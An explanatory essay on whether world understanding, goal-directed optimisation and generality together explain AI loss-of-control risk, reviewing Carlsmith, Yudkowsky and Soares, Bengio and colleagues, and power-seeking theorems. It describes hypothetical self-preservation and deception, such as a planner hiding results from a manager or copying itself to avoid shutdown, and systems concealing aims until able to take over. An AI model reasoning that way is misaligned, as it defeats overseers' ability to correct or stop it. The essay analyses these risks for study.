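# Does combining world understanding with goal-directed optimisation explain dangerous AI?

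## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Many researchers who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to be dangerous describe a system that understands how the world works, searches for actions that achieve a goal, and can do both in almost any field. The combination view holds that the danger comes from one system having all these properties. Its supporters mainly worry about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes. Published versions of the view differ in the properties they list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, names autonomy, generality and intelligence.

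### A weather forecaster and a chess engine

GraphCast is a weather model trained on data. It takes the current state of the global atmosphere, described by hundreds of variables, and predicts the state a short time later. It then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next until it has a medium-range forecast.

A world model is an internal representation that predicts what will happen next, including what would follow from a given action. In the usual notation, a full world model estimates P(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and an action a. GraphCast has most of a world model, but its forecasts do not include the action a. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) classes it as a simulator, not an agentic world model, because it selects no interventions. The paper also acknowledges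 that researchers do not agree on what "world model" means. World understanding is how accurate and broad a system's world model is, including its knowledge of people and institutions. GraphCast's world model is accurate but covers only the atmosphere.

A conventional chess engine, by contrast, generates the legal moves in a position, then the replies to each, then the replies to those. It scores the positions it reaches and plays the move that leads to the best score. This is optimisation, which means searching among possible outputs or actions for those that score best against some objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes planning in these terms, and adds that in practice an agent only needs a plan that is good enough. Training GraphCast was also optimisation, since learning is a search for whatever best fits an objective.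 But that search ended before the finished model made a forecast, and its objective was accuracy, not a particular kind of weather.

The chess engine has some goal-directedness because it favours one outcome over another. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour centres on bringing about particular outcomes and adapts when obstacles appear. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats a chess program as goal-directed because it moves reliably towards checkmate whatever the opponent does, whether or not it wants to win.

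The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* offers a sharper test of goal-directedness, using two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules, while the other looks it up in a giant table. They play identically until the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses. The first program then still plays perfectly, but the second loses to almost anyone. Goal-directedness therefore shows in how a program behaves in new circumstances, and even a long record of past behaviour may not reveal it.

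An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts in them to achieve goals. Agency comes in degrees, and the chess engine has a little of it. A system's affordances are the actions open to it through its tools, permissions, network access and contact with people. The chess engine's affordances are the legal moves. Bengio and colleagues distinguish affordances from intelligence with the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may understand everything but be unable to act. They also warn that a system confined to an isolated computer still has some affordances if human operators read its output. Autonomy, a separate property, is how far a system acts without step-by-step human instruction or approval.

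The last term, generality, is the range of domains and tasks in which a system is competent. It is also a matter of degree, as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) stresses. The chess engine has almost no generality. Its world model represents the 64 squares of the board exactly, but includes neither the computer it runs on nor the person who might switch that computer off. A shutdown in mid-game would stop it from winning, but it cannot search for ways to prevent one because nothing in its model corresponds to a shutdown. The combination view starts from the idea that the same kind of search, given a model of the whole world and the skill to act in it, would extend to actions outside the game, including ways to prevent a shutdown.

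### Explicit parts and trained networks

In the chess engine, the two components are separate. One routine applies the rules and another searches for moves, so deleting the search leaves only the rules, which are harmless. Bengio and colleagues use Go to show how unequal in size the two components can be. The rules, which are the world model, take about a page of code, while playing well takes a comparatively large neural network.

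A developer can also train a network to output a move directly from a chess position, without examining any line of play. Anything the network has learned about consequences is stored in its numerical weights, mixed with everything else it has learned. "World model" and "planner" then describe the network's behaviour rather than separate components. The same is true of large language models, which developers train end to end to continue text, without a separate module that lists causes and effects.

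According to Bengio and colleagues, a language model that has only learned to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed. Further training on instructions and human ratings usually makes it so. Even without that training, a surrounding program can put a goal into the model's input at every step and carry out whatever the model proposes. The model itself is unchanged, but the model and program together are goal-directed. "One system" in the statement of the combination view therefore has to mean the model together with any program built around it.

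This makes the claim harder to test. When the parts are separate, an engineer can remove one and look at what remains. In a trained network, researchers have to infer an ingredient from behaviour or from the network's internals. Looking for a search process will not settle whether the network pursues goals, since *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* concludes that such a search is neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directedness. A program that searches for actions whose names begin with the letter A is hardly pursuing a goal, and many people pursue goals although no goal is written in the brain. There are also theorems on the separate question of whether a network with broad skill at pursuing goals must contain a world model.

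### Capability and propensity, misuse and loss of control

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts an account from philosophy on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at something if it "tried". Propensity is how often, and under what conditions, the system uses that capability. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that can give someone instructions for making a bioweapon but does not. The model has a dangerous capability, meaning one that could cause severe harm if used, but lacks the propensity to use it.

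World understanding and generality are capabilities. Goal-directedness involves both a capability, how well a system can pursue a goal, and a propensity, which goals it pursues without being asked. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study that measures power-seeking, holds that loss of control requires both capabilities and propensities, and it draws on lists that class "agency" as a capability and "power-seeking" as a propensity. So a system could have all three ingredients of the combination view and still have only the goals its users intend. Supporters of the view need a further argument to get from having goals to having harmful ones. The usual argument is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give reasons to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

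"Dangerous" can also refer to either misuse or loss of control. In misuse, a person sets out to do harm and the AI system helps, perhaps while working exactly as its designers intended. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define loss of control as one or more systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses the term far more broadly. It ties control to setting goals and achieving them, and under that definition people can lose some control to systems well below superintelligence, and have been able to for a long time. Evidence for loss of control in this broad sense does little to establish loss of control in the report's narrower sense.

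The ingredients matter differently for misalignment and misuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists separate factors for each. For an AI system acting against its designers' intentions, the factors are capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence, the degree of misalignment, and the weakness of safeguards. The list for misuse keeps capability, access and weak safeguards, and adds the severity of the misuse. It omits autonomy and strategic competence, though Sienicki and Sienicki caution that leaving a factor off a simplified list does not prove it irrelevant. The misuse list is shorter because a malicious user brings the goal and can do much of the planning, so the machine need only supply knowledge. A system that only predicts, like GraphCast but trained on pathogens, could be very dangerous in the hands of such a user.

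The combination view is therefore most plausible as a claim about loss of control. On this view, an AI system poses a serious risk of escaping human correction when, and to the extent that, a single working system combines accurate and broad world understanding, goal-directed optimisation and generality. Generality overlaps with broad understanding, since a system competent in many fields presumably understands them, so anyone who counts it separately needs to explain what it adds. One answer is that a system could know how a laboratory or a bank works without being able to run one.

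### What "explains" could mean

The claim could mean that world understanding and goal-directed optimisation are each necessary for dangerous AI, that together they are sufficient, or that adding one of them to an otherwise similar system makes it dangerous. One of these readings can be true while another is false, and they need different evidence.

If each ingredient is necessary, a system that lacks one poses no serious risk of loss of control. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues defend a version of this claim with a slightly different list (affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence). They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would deal with "most categories of loss-of-control risk", which leaves room for exceptions. One clear case of a system escaping control without one of the ingredients would refute the strict version, but supporting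 it is harder. Chess engines and weather models have never escaped control, as the claim predicts, but more complete systems haven't caused an irreversible loss of control either, so the lack of incidents is only weak evidence that a missing ingredient kept the simpler systems safe.

Sufficiency is a much stronger claim, because it means that any system combining the ingredients will be dangerous. A system that clearly had all of them and the access to do harm, yet stayed correctable through long and varied use, would count against it. Defenders could reply that the ingredients were not yet strong enough, so the claim can't be refuted unless they state the required level beforehand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that gives the system an opening. The combination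 view covers the first and part of the second but omits the third, so on the report's account the ingredients cannot be sufficient.

The difference-making claim is that, of two systems alike in other respects, the one with more of an ingredient is more dangerous. This claim is more modest and the easiest to test. A controlled comparison could place the same model, with and without training to pursue goals, in the same simulated office with the same permissions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates what this method can show, though on a harmless subject. One of its example questions offers $10 for certain, $30 with 50% probability or $500 with 1% probability. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a system that is too cautious or too reckless chooses badly even if it can do the arithmetic. Across four propensities, including risk aversion, the study found that systems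 with similar capabilities differed predictably in performance when their propensities differed.

Such comparisons have a weakness as tests of the combination view, because training a model to pursue goals may also teach it more about the world, changing both ingredients at once.

### Whether the ingredients multiply or add

Suppose, for illustration, that someone could score world understanding (U), goal-directed optimisation (G) and generality (B, for breadth) from 0 to 1. If danger behaves like the product U × G × B, it falls to zero when any one score does, whereas if it behaves like the sum U + G + B, it loses only that score's share.

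The two rules can rank the same systems in opposite orders. A specialist system that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a sum of 1.9 and a product of 0.081. An all-rounder that scores 0.6 on each has a sum of 1.8 and a product of 0.216. The specialist is therefore slightly more dangerous when the scores are added, but the all-rounder is more than two and a half times as dangerous when they are multiplied. The choice of rule also changes how much a safety measure appears to reduce the danger. Halving the all-rounder's goal-directedness cuts the product in half but the sum by only a sixth.

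Published statements do not consistently use one of the two rules. The Singapore Consensus says that risks generally increase with autonomy, generality and intelligence, which fits either rule. It then says that a future self-driving car better than any human driver would pose a negligible loss-of-control risk because its generality is low, which fits only a rule close to multiplication.

Sienicki and Sienicki object to multiplying as a general rule. Any zero forces the whole score to zero, and they want a specific justification for that in each pathway to harm. Their counterexamples are simple enough. A single action may have lasting effects after the system has stopped running. A system with no direct access to tools can still influence events if people act on what it writes. They offer a more flexible form, in which each factor zᵢ has a weight of its own and each pair has an extra weight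 for occurring together:

score = σ(b₀ + Σ bᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ)

Here σ is a smooth function that turns the total into a score. If the pair weights bᵢⱼ are zero, the ingredients' contributions inside the bracket simply add. If the pair weights are large, an ingredient's effect depends mostly on which others are present. The formula includes only single ingredients and pairs, whereas the combination view would put most of the weight on an additional term, the product of all three ingredients. Nobody has measured any of these weights, and the formula is offered only as an illustration.

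The interpretation of an experiment depends on whether world understanding and goal-directedness multiply or add. If they multiply, making a system with little world understanding more goal-directed should barely raise the danger, so a null result with a weak model would not count against the combination view. If they add, the same increase in goal-directedness should raise the danger by the same amount in any system.

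Several views compete with this one. Some researchers hold that the pursuit of goals is the dangerous part, and that understanding without it is comparatively safe. Others locate the danger outside the AI system, in the people who misuse it, the organisations that deploy it and the access they grant. Others argue that a system doesn't need to be general to be dangerous, since a narrow ability connected to a powerful interface could do enough damage. Under the standard accounts of agentic capability (how well a system can complete multi-step tasks with little human direction), researchers would track that one ability as it grows, without dividing it into ingredients.

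## The view that the combination makes AI dangerous

Supporters of the combination view agree that AI becomes dangerous when one system has several properties at once, but they divide those properties up differently. Four published versions show how much their lists overlap.

### Four lists of ingredients

The shortest list has two entries, prediction and steering. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement to the book, they define intelligence by the work it does. Prediction is anticipating what will happen, and steering is bringing about a chosen outcome. The stock market predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers chess games toward a win. The two have almost nothing in common inside, but the definition covers only the work they do. Prediction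 corresponds closely to world understanding, and steering to goal-directed optimisation. Generality isn't a separate entry, though the superintelligence Yudkowsky and Soares fear would be far more general than a chess program.

A more exacting list comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It has three entries:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
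- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models are accurate enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve.

As a rough test of strategic awareness, Carlsmith asks whether the system could use its models to answer, about as well as a person could, questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use those models when it plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans ahead, but it models only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan because someone asked for one lacks the second property, since it doesn't choose its words to advance an objective.

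In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) reads the letters of AGI (usually "artificial general intelligence") as autonomy, generality and intelligence, where intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. In March 2025, Aguirre regarded humans as the only systems high in all three. Aguirre proposed strict liability for developers of AI systems high in all three, which means they would pay for harm even if nobody proved them at fault. Developers who could show that one property was missing or reliably manageable would face only ordinary fault-based liability.

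The Singapore Consensus borrows this scheme and illustrates it with examples. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, has high intelligence in one domain but little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawnmower has autonomy but little intelligence or generality. A future self-driving car would have autonomy and intelligence without generality. The Consensus then gives a way to limit each property: confining what an agent can do, removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and using a less capable model where that is enough.

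All three systems lack generality, so these examples fit the claim that generality alone makes AI hard to control just as well as they fit the scheme. Isolating the effect of autonomy would require a system that is general and highly intelligent but passive. Aguirre describes such a system, and also a general, autonomous assistant of modest intelligence, but uses them as categories for setting liability and gives no evidence of how either behaves.

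The fourth version, from Bengio and colleagues, combines affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. They include both knowledge and reasoning in intelligence and treat planning as a kind of reasoning, whereas Aguirre puts planning under autonomy. Bengio and colleagues don't list generality, but they address it in their remedies, which include narrowing an AI system's knowledge to one domain, restricting its actions and shortening the period over which it can plan.

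| Version | World understanding | Goal-directed optimisation | Generality | Freedom to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Prediction | Steering | Not listed | Not listed |
| Carlsmith | Strategic awareness | Agentic planning | Not required: superiority at some powerful tasks is enough | Not required |
| Aguirre | Part of intelligence | Part of autonomy | Listed | Part of autonomy |
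| Bengio and colleagues | Part of intelligence | Goal-directedness | Not listed | Affordances |

All four versions include world understanding and some form of goal pursuit, but they differ in the last two columns, and this has practical consequences. For example, Carlsmith explicitly allows a system that can only answer questions to count as an agentic planner if it chooses its answers to advance an objective. Under Aguirre's proposal, the developer of the same system could argue for the lighter form of liability because the system is passive.

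Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe needs six premises, and the first is only that systems with the listed properties become possible and affordable to build. The others are that developers have strong incentives to build them, that systems which won't seek power are much harder to build than systems which will but still look attractive, that some deployed systems seek power in damaging ways, that this grows until humanity permanently loses control, and that the loss is an existential catastrophe. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of the first premise coming true by 2070 at about 65% and the chance of all six at about 5%, which implies about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems become feasible. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to above 10% in May 2022.

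### Why the whole could exceed the parts

One reason to expect the combination to be more than the sum of its parts is that small errors in prediction ruin long plans. If a plan has 100 steps, each step goes as predicted with probability 0.99, and a single failure sinks the plan, it succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising the probability for each step to 0.999 raises the plan's chance of success to about 90%. The same improvement adds less than one percentage point on a one-step task, but on a 1,000-step plan it raises the chance of success from almost zero to about 37%. Better world understanding therefore helps a system that makes long plans far more than one that doesn't, and long plans are worth attempting only with a good model. Aguirre uses a similar calculation to explain how reliable people are at everyday work, showing that a 20-step task needs about 97% reliability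 at each step to succeed half the time.

The arithmetic assumes that steps fail independently and that the system can't recover. If the system notices each failure and can retry the step once, both attempts fail only one time in 10,000, and the 100-step plan succeeds about 99% of the time even at the lower accuracy. Adapting to obstacles is part of what goal-directedness means, so persistence can make up for a mediocre world model wherever mistakes are reversible. Persistence helps less when a plan depends on people not noticing it, because the first visible mistake may end it.

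A planner that compares thousands of options and takes the one with the best predicted result tends to pick an option that its world model overrates. A wider search makes the model's errors matter more. A strong optimiser with poor world understanding may do damage, but much of it will be clumsy.

A general system has more ways to reach a goal. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI system without robots could still pay people to carry out tasks, hack infrastructure or covertly influence leaders. If a system had three independent 100-step routes to the same end, each with a 37% chance of working, at least one would work about 75% of the time, compared with 37% for a narrow system with only one route. The 75% figure is too high if a failed first attempt puts people on guard against the other routes.

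A planner whose world model includes its operators can also work against their attempts to repair the harm it causes. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, in which contamination spreads and is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the people cleaning it. Carlsmith considers an AI's resistance the main reason such a failure could grow to an existential scale, when people would normally notice and contain a malfunction.

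### From an ordinary goal to a search for power

None of this explains why a system would work against its operators. Instrumental convergence is meant to explain that, and an example with invented numbers shows the roles of world understanding and goal-directed optimisation. Suppose a company gives an AI system the goal of finishing a six-month search for a better battery material, and there is a 20% chance that staff will shut the system down to save money before it finishes.

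1. The planner scores plans by one criterion, whether the search gets finished. Nothing in the criterion mentions survival.
2. The world model predicts that the search will succeed with probability 0.9 if the system keeps running and will fail if it stops.
3. The world model also represents the shutdown as an event with causes, including a budget meeting, a manager's opinion and a command on a particular server. A chess engine's model has no such entry.
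4. The planner generates candidate plans. Some of them act on those causes, for example by hiding a bad result from the manager or copying the system to another server.
5. The planner compares scores. Leaving the staff alone gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A plan that cuts the chance of shutdown to 2% gives 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.88.
6. The planner carries out the higher-scoring plan, and the world model keeps track of whether it is working.

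This reasoning hardly depends on the battery material. It also applies to translating an archive or running a shop, provided that success takes time and needs the system to be running. The argument for acquiring money or computing power has the same form. Bengio and colleagues also list greater control over the environment, knowledge of it and self-improvement as useful subgoals. They argue that a system weaker than its overseers would do better to hide its aims until it could achieve them.

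The incentive is real but not very robust. The second plan no longer scores best if the system's criterion subtracts more than 0.16 for interfering with staff. The same is true if the staff have more than about an 18% chance of discovering the interference and immediately shutting the system down, even when the criterion counts only the battery material. A system that could finish in ten minutes would also gain little by interfering. Whether having a goal leads to power-seeking therefore depends on what else the criterion counts and how likely the system is to be caught.

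### What the power-seeking theorems establish

Several researchers have tried to replace such examples with proofs. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) examines two of the best-known attempts and distinguishes three claims that they tend to conflate. The weakest is that power would help to achieve a wide range of goals. The next is that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power. The strongest, which the argument for catastrophe requires, is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad would find money useful for many goals but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

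An early model of resource use, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015, includes a toy universe divided into regions filled with bits. The agent can use up a 1 in any region to gain a unit of energy, and use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to maximise the total number of 1s, weighted by region. If the region where humans live has a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 3, using up a 1 in the human region to create a 1 in the other loses 1 and gains 3, so the agent strips the human region. Thorstad replies that the weights come from the designers. If the weights were swapped, the same agent would move resources to the human region.

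Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in 2021. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a set of states with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function R gives each state a reward, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that come later. Let V*(s, γ) be the highest total reward obtainable from state s. The power of a state is then

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

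where E is the average over the reward functions that might apply. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, since power concerns the future, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Roughly, the theorems state that if the possible futures from one state include a relabelled copy of those from another, the first state has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards. When an action leads to the richer region and another to the poorer one, the first action also tends to be optimal. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself, so it comes out badly.

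To see what "most" means, suppose a very patient agent can either shut down or stay on and then settle in one of three other states. Four different rewards can be distributed among the four final states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and staying on is optimal in the other 18. The proof concerns agents that act optimally in their environment, so it assumes perfect world understanding and perfect planning, and can't be used to estimate how much of either a real system would need.

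The simplest of Thorstad's objections is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would gather resources at others' expense. By "power" they also just mean being well placed to achieve one's goals. Their theorems allow for an agent that shuts down because doing so best serves its goal.

A second objection is that counting shuffled rewards describes what would happen if nobody chose the rewards. Thorstad imagines someone who can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these acts would rank one of the other acts above helping, but this gives no reason to expect a decent person to attack her. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later speculated that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced system, and that most of these goals would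 favour power. Thorstad answers that this goes well beyond anything they proved, and that designers don't pick settings at random.

In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. In the small case above, replacing shutdown with 97 such states would make Dreamland the best choice in 97% of shufflings. Sophisticated agents might see that Dreamland is no different from being switched off, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour. Or they might enter it, which would give designers an easy way to make them harmless.

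This seems decisive against using the count as a forecast. It does less damage to the battery example, which doesn't rely on counting states. A switched-off system can't finish the search, however finely a theorist divides up the condition of being switched off. The informal argument therefore still applies to systems with goals of the right sort, and its importance depends on how likely such goals are. Thorstad also complains that the theorists imagine agents wise enough to defeat humanity yet too foolish to grasp the reasons against doing so. Understanding those reasons is part of world understanding, and Thorstad notes that existing systems already reproduce many human moral judgements. A system could understand the reasons without caring about them, but Thorstad asks for an argument that advanced systems wouldn't care.

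### Why accuracy converges and the destination does not

Yudkowsky and Soares make an argument of that kind, starting from the fact that reality supplies a standard for predictions. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of rain. If the reward equals the probability given to whatever happens, the forecaster does better by exaggerating. Reporting 100% earns 0.8 on average, while reporting 80% earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) If the reward is the logarithm of that probability, the honest report does better, because reporting 80% earns −0.50 on average and reporting 99% earns −0.93. Other rules reward honesty too, but only the logarithm also gives the same total whether one scores the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two. AI developers use this rule when they train models to predict.

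As a result, good predictors with the same information tend to make similar predictions. Any system that becomes good at predicting the view from a window will predict a blue, grey or black sky. Developers can often fix a mistaken prediction by adding data and computing power, even if they don't know what caused the mistake.

Steering has no equivalent standard, since two equally skilled generals on opposite sides may want opposite outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a result from decision theory. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities by its own standards or behaves as though it had probabilities and a utility function, which ranks outcomes and fixes how they trade off. Evidence can correct the probabilities, but the utility function can be anything. Yudkowsky and Soares call the destination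 a free parameter and write, "Accuracy converges; steering does not." They accept that some steering skills apply to every destination, just as an instructor can teach people to drive without knowing where they want to go.

If this is right, more training makes a system's world model more accurate almost automatically, and makes the system better at achieving its goals. But nothing in the process moves those goals towards what people would choose, because the system could game any simple score of how good they are. The argument therefore answers part of Thorstad's demand, because a system could understand human morality well enough to predict it perfectly without being motivated by it.

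The theorem doesn't establish that an AI's goal will be bad. The goal is "free" in the sense that competence doesn't determine it, but other things may. Driving skill doesn't determine where a taxi goes, yet most taxis go where the passenger asks. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that ways of aiming an AI system well should exist in principle. They expect failure because of practical difficulties with training, which the theorem doesn't address.

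The theorem is also weaker evidence than it looks that capable systems will have goals at all. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) point out that nearly any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function, including functions too unstructured to count as goals. A system that always does what its user asks has a utility function in this sense. But the battery argument works only if the system has a lasting preference for some state of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that even excellent prediction requires steering, so they disagree with Bengio and colleagues, who hope to build a powerful predictor without goals.

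### Which kind of power a planner would want

Even a system with lasting goals might not want the kind of power that threatens people. Levinstein and Rushing distinguish three meanings of "power". Resource control is the ability to direct things that matter to humanity, such as money, materials and other people's decisions. Goal-robust power is being well placed to achieve one's own goal whatever happens. Goal-agnostic power is being well placed to achieve many different goals, a concept mainly useful to an observer who doesn't know what the agent wants.

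They argue that a capable planner will seek the second kind. Someone travelling to an airport with money for a taxi has more of it than someone who will be stranded if the bus breaks down. Similarly, a chess player takes the centre of the board before knowing how the game will end. But existential risk comes mainly from the first kind, and the second leads to it only for some goals and circumstances. A mathematician who wants to prove theorems needs to stay alive and have some money, and would cross the street for $10 million, but might not spend years getting rich. Levinstein and Rushing imagine an AI system that wants to calculate the digits of π. It might seize the world's chip factories, or it might conclude that a healthy human economy, which makes and improves chips and repairs itself, is a more dependable source of them.

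Better world understanding could sometimes make a system less dangerous, which complicates the combination view. Levinstein and Rushing say robust planning requires a system to separate what it believes from what it wants, judge which plans are fragile, work backwards from its goal, and break each requirement into smaller ones. A system that does all this well will notice how much it depends on people. This is reassuring only while the dependence lasts, and a good planner might see its dependence on people who can switch it off as a fragile point in its plan. Levinstein and Rushing expect that an advanced system would, in most cases, protect its own survival or that of a successor with the same goals. They say taking over could be among its best options in some circumstances, such as when it sees humans as a threat to that survival or needs large amounts of a material that people also need.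 They call for agnosticism about whether AI systems would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence, and give a personal estimate of 25% that an advanced system would.

### What else has to be true before a planner seeks power

In a 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power, Carlsmith conceded that some earlier work had left instrumental convergence too vague. The argument has to show that a system's reason to seek power outweighs everything else the system cares about, not just that it has such a reason. The essay sets out three groups of conditions for the standard kind of "rogue" behaviour, meaning attempts to gain or keep power in ways that people didn't intend.

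The first group concerns agency:

- The system can search over plans, choose between them by some criteria and carry them out.
- Planning drives its behaviour in the case at hand. A language model might be able to plan without a plan determining what it writes.
- Its behaviour has enough execution coherence, which means that it goes on to carry out the plan it chose and doesn't abandon it for other priorities.
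- Its search includes at least one rogue option.

The last condition is needed because a system may be able to recognise a path to power without ever considering it. Recognising the path takes a good world model, but a system with such a model may still never examine the path, even if it would have rated it highly. High scores for world understanding and planning therefore don't guarantee that the system will apply both to the dangerous option.

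The second group concerns motivation. Some part of the system must aim at outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for it to get power and then use it. Helping a company grow over five years might meet this condition, but a programming task due in ten minutes is unlikely to, even if extra computing power would help with it.

The third group concerns incentives, and Carlsmith considers it the most neglected. A system compares its best rogue option with its best ordinary one. The example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system for $10 million, with an even chance of success, but would then have to live on the run. Four quantities matter: how much she wants the money in those circumstances (ambition, A), how much she dislikes the lying and stealing involved (inhibition, I), how much she fears failing (failure aversion, F), and how content she is with her job (satisfaction,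 N). In a simplified form, if p is the chance of success, the theft is worth attempting when

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > N

With invented values of A = 10, I = 3, F = 8 and N = 1, the left side is −0.5 when p = 0.5, so she stays honest. The theft becomes attractive only when p rises above 0.6. That change comes entirely from the odds, since her knowledge, planning ability and wishes stay the same.

Carlsmith uses this framework to explain why proponents of the classic arguments sounded so confident. They often assumed a superintelligent system with a "decisive strategic advantage", enough of a lead over everyone else to take over the world. If takeover is also very easy, p is close to 1 and the fear of failure has almost no effect on the decision. With many paths available, the system can probably find one that conflicts with few of its inhibitions, so I shrinks as well. The decision then depends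 almost entirely on whether A exceeds N, and even a weak preference for having power would be enough. This is a partial reply to Thorstad and to Levinstein and Rushing, whose objections are strongest when seizing power is risky or difficult and much weaker when it is easy. A system that strongly objected to disempowering people by any means would still decline to take over.

Carlsmith thinks real systems are likely to meet the first two groups of conditions by default, because companies want AI systems that can run projects for weeks or manage a business. Existing AI agents, in Carlsmith's view, already meet many of the conditions. The third group is much less certain, even for superintelligent systems. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that one system could gain a decisive advantage, especially if progress is fast, but thinks people may well be able to prevent it. A broader kind of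 vulnerability looks harder to avoid, in which people keep control only because AI systems don't choose to seek power or because active efforts to restrict their options succeed.

In that situation the same planner could be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. Developers could change its motives, its options or both. Carlsmith compares this with how societies reduce crime, by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong.

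## How standard accounts of agentic capability compare

Most researchers who study AI agents want to know how long a task an agent can finish, how closely people should supervise it, or which systems a rule should cover. They didn't design their accounts to explain a catastrophe or support the combination view, which makes it useful to check whether those accounts also include world understanding and goal-directed optimisation.

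*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, notes that no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted. This is less of a problem than it could be, because most accounts treat agency as a matter of degree and list the properties that increase it.

### Agents seen from outside

The catalogue's compilers chose their entries by four properties, which Chan, Salganik and colleagues set out in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023):

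- Underspecification: the system can reach a goal without detailed instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or makes predictions a long way ahead.

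Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers and writes up the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest, so the user no longer decides which papers matter. They distinguish agency from autonomy, which they see as closest to directness of impact. A factory robot may run for long periods without an operator, but it affects only the product it is making, and they don't count it as having agency.

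Chan and colleagues' version of goal-directedness is easier to satisfy than the combination view's. A system only has to act as if it had an objective, so the noughts-and-crosses program that looks up its moves in a table would qualify, although it fails as soon as the rules change. Prediction appears only as part of long-term planning, and none of the four properties covers what the system knows about people or institutions. This suits the paper's aim of helping people anticipate harms from systems that developers don't fully control, because a system can harm people without understanding them.

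In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel want to help regulators match safeguards to agents. They rate an agent from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy combines how much the agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. An agent with a few minor actions in the physical world therefore gets the same rating, 3, as one with complete control of a simulation. Goal complexity is how elaborate a goal the agent can handle. At level 1 it pursues a single aim directly, at level 4 it splits an aim into many subgoals and balances them, and at level 5 it can also generate goals of its own. They rated four systems:

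| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't combine the ratings into a danger score, and such a score could be misleading. The Waymo would score highest whether the levels were added or multiplied, yet the Singapore Consensus considers the loss-of-control risk negligible even for better self-driving cars. The car rates highly because it acts on the physical world without a driver. That is a good reason to regulate it, but it has little to do with whether the car would resist correction.

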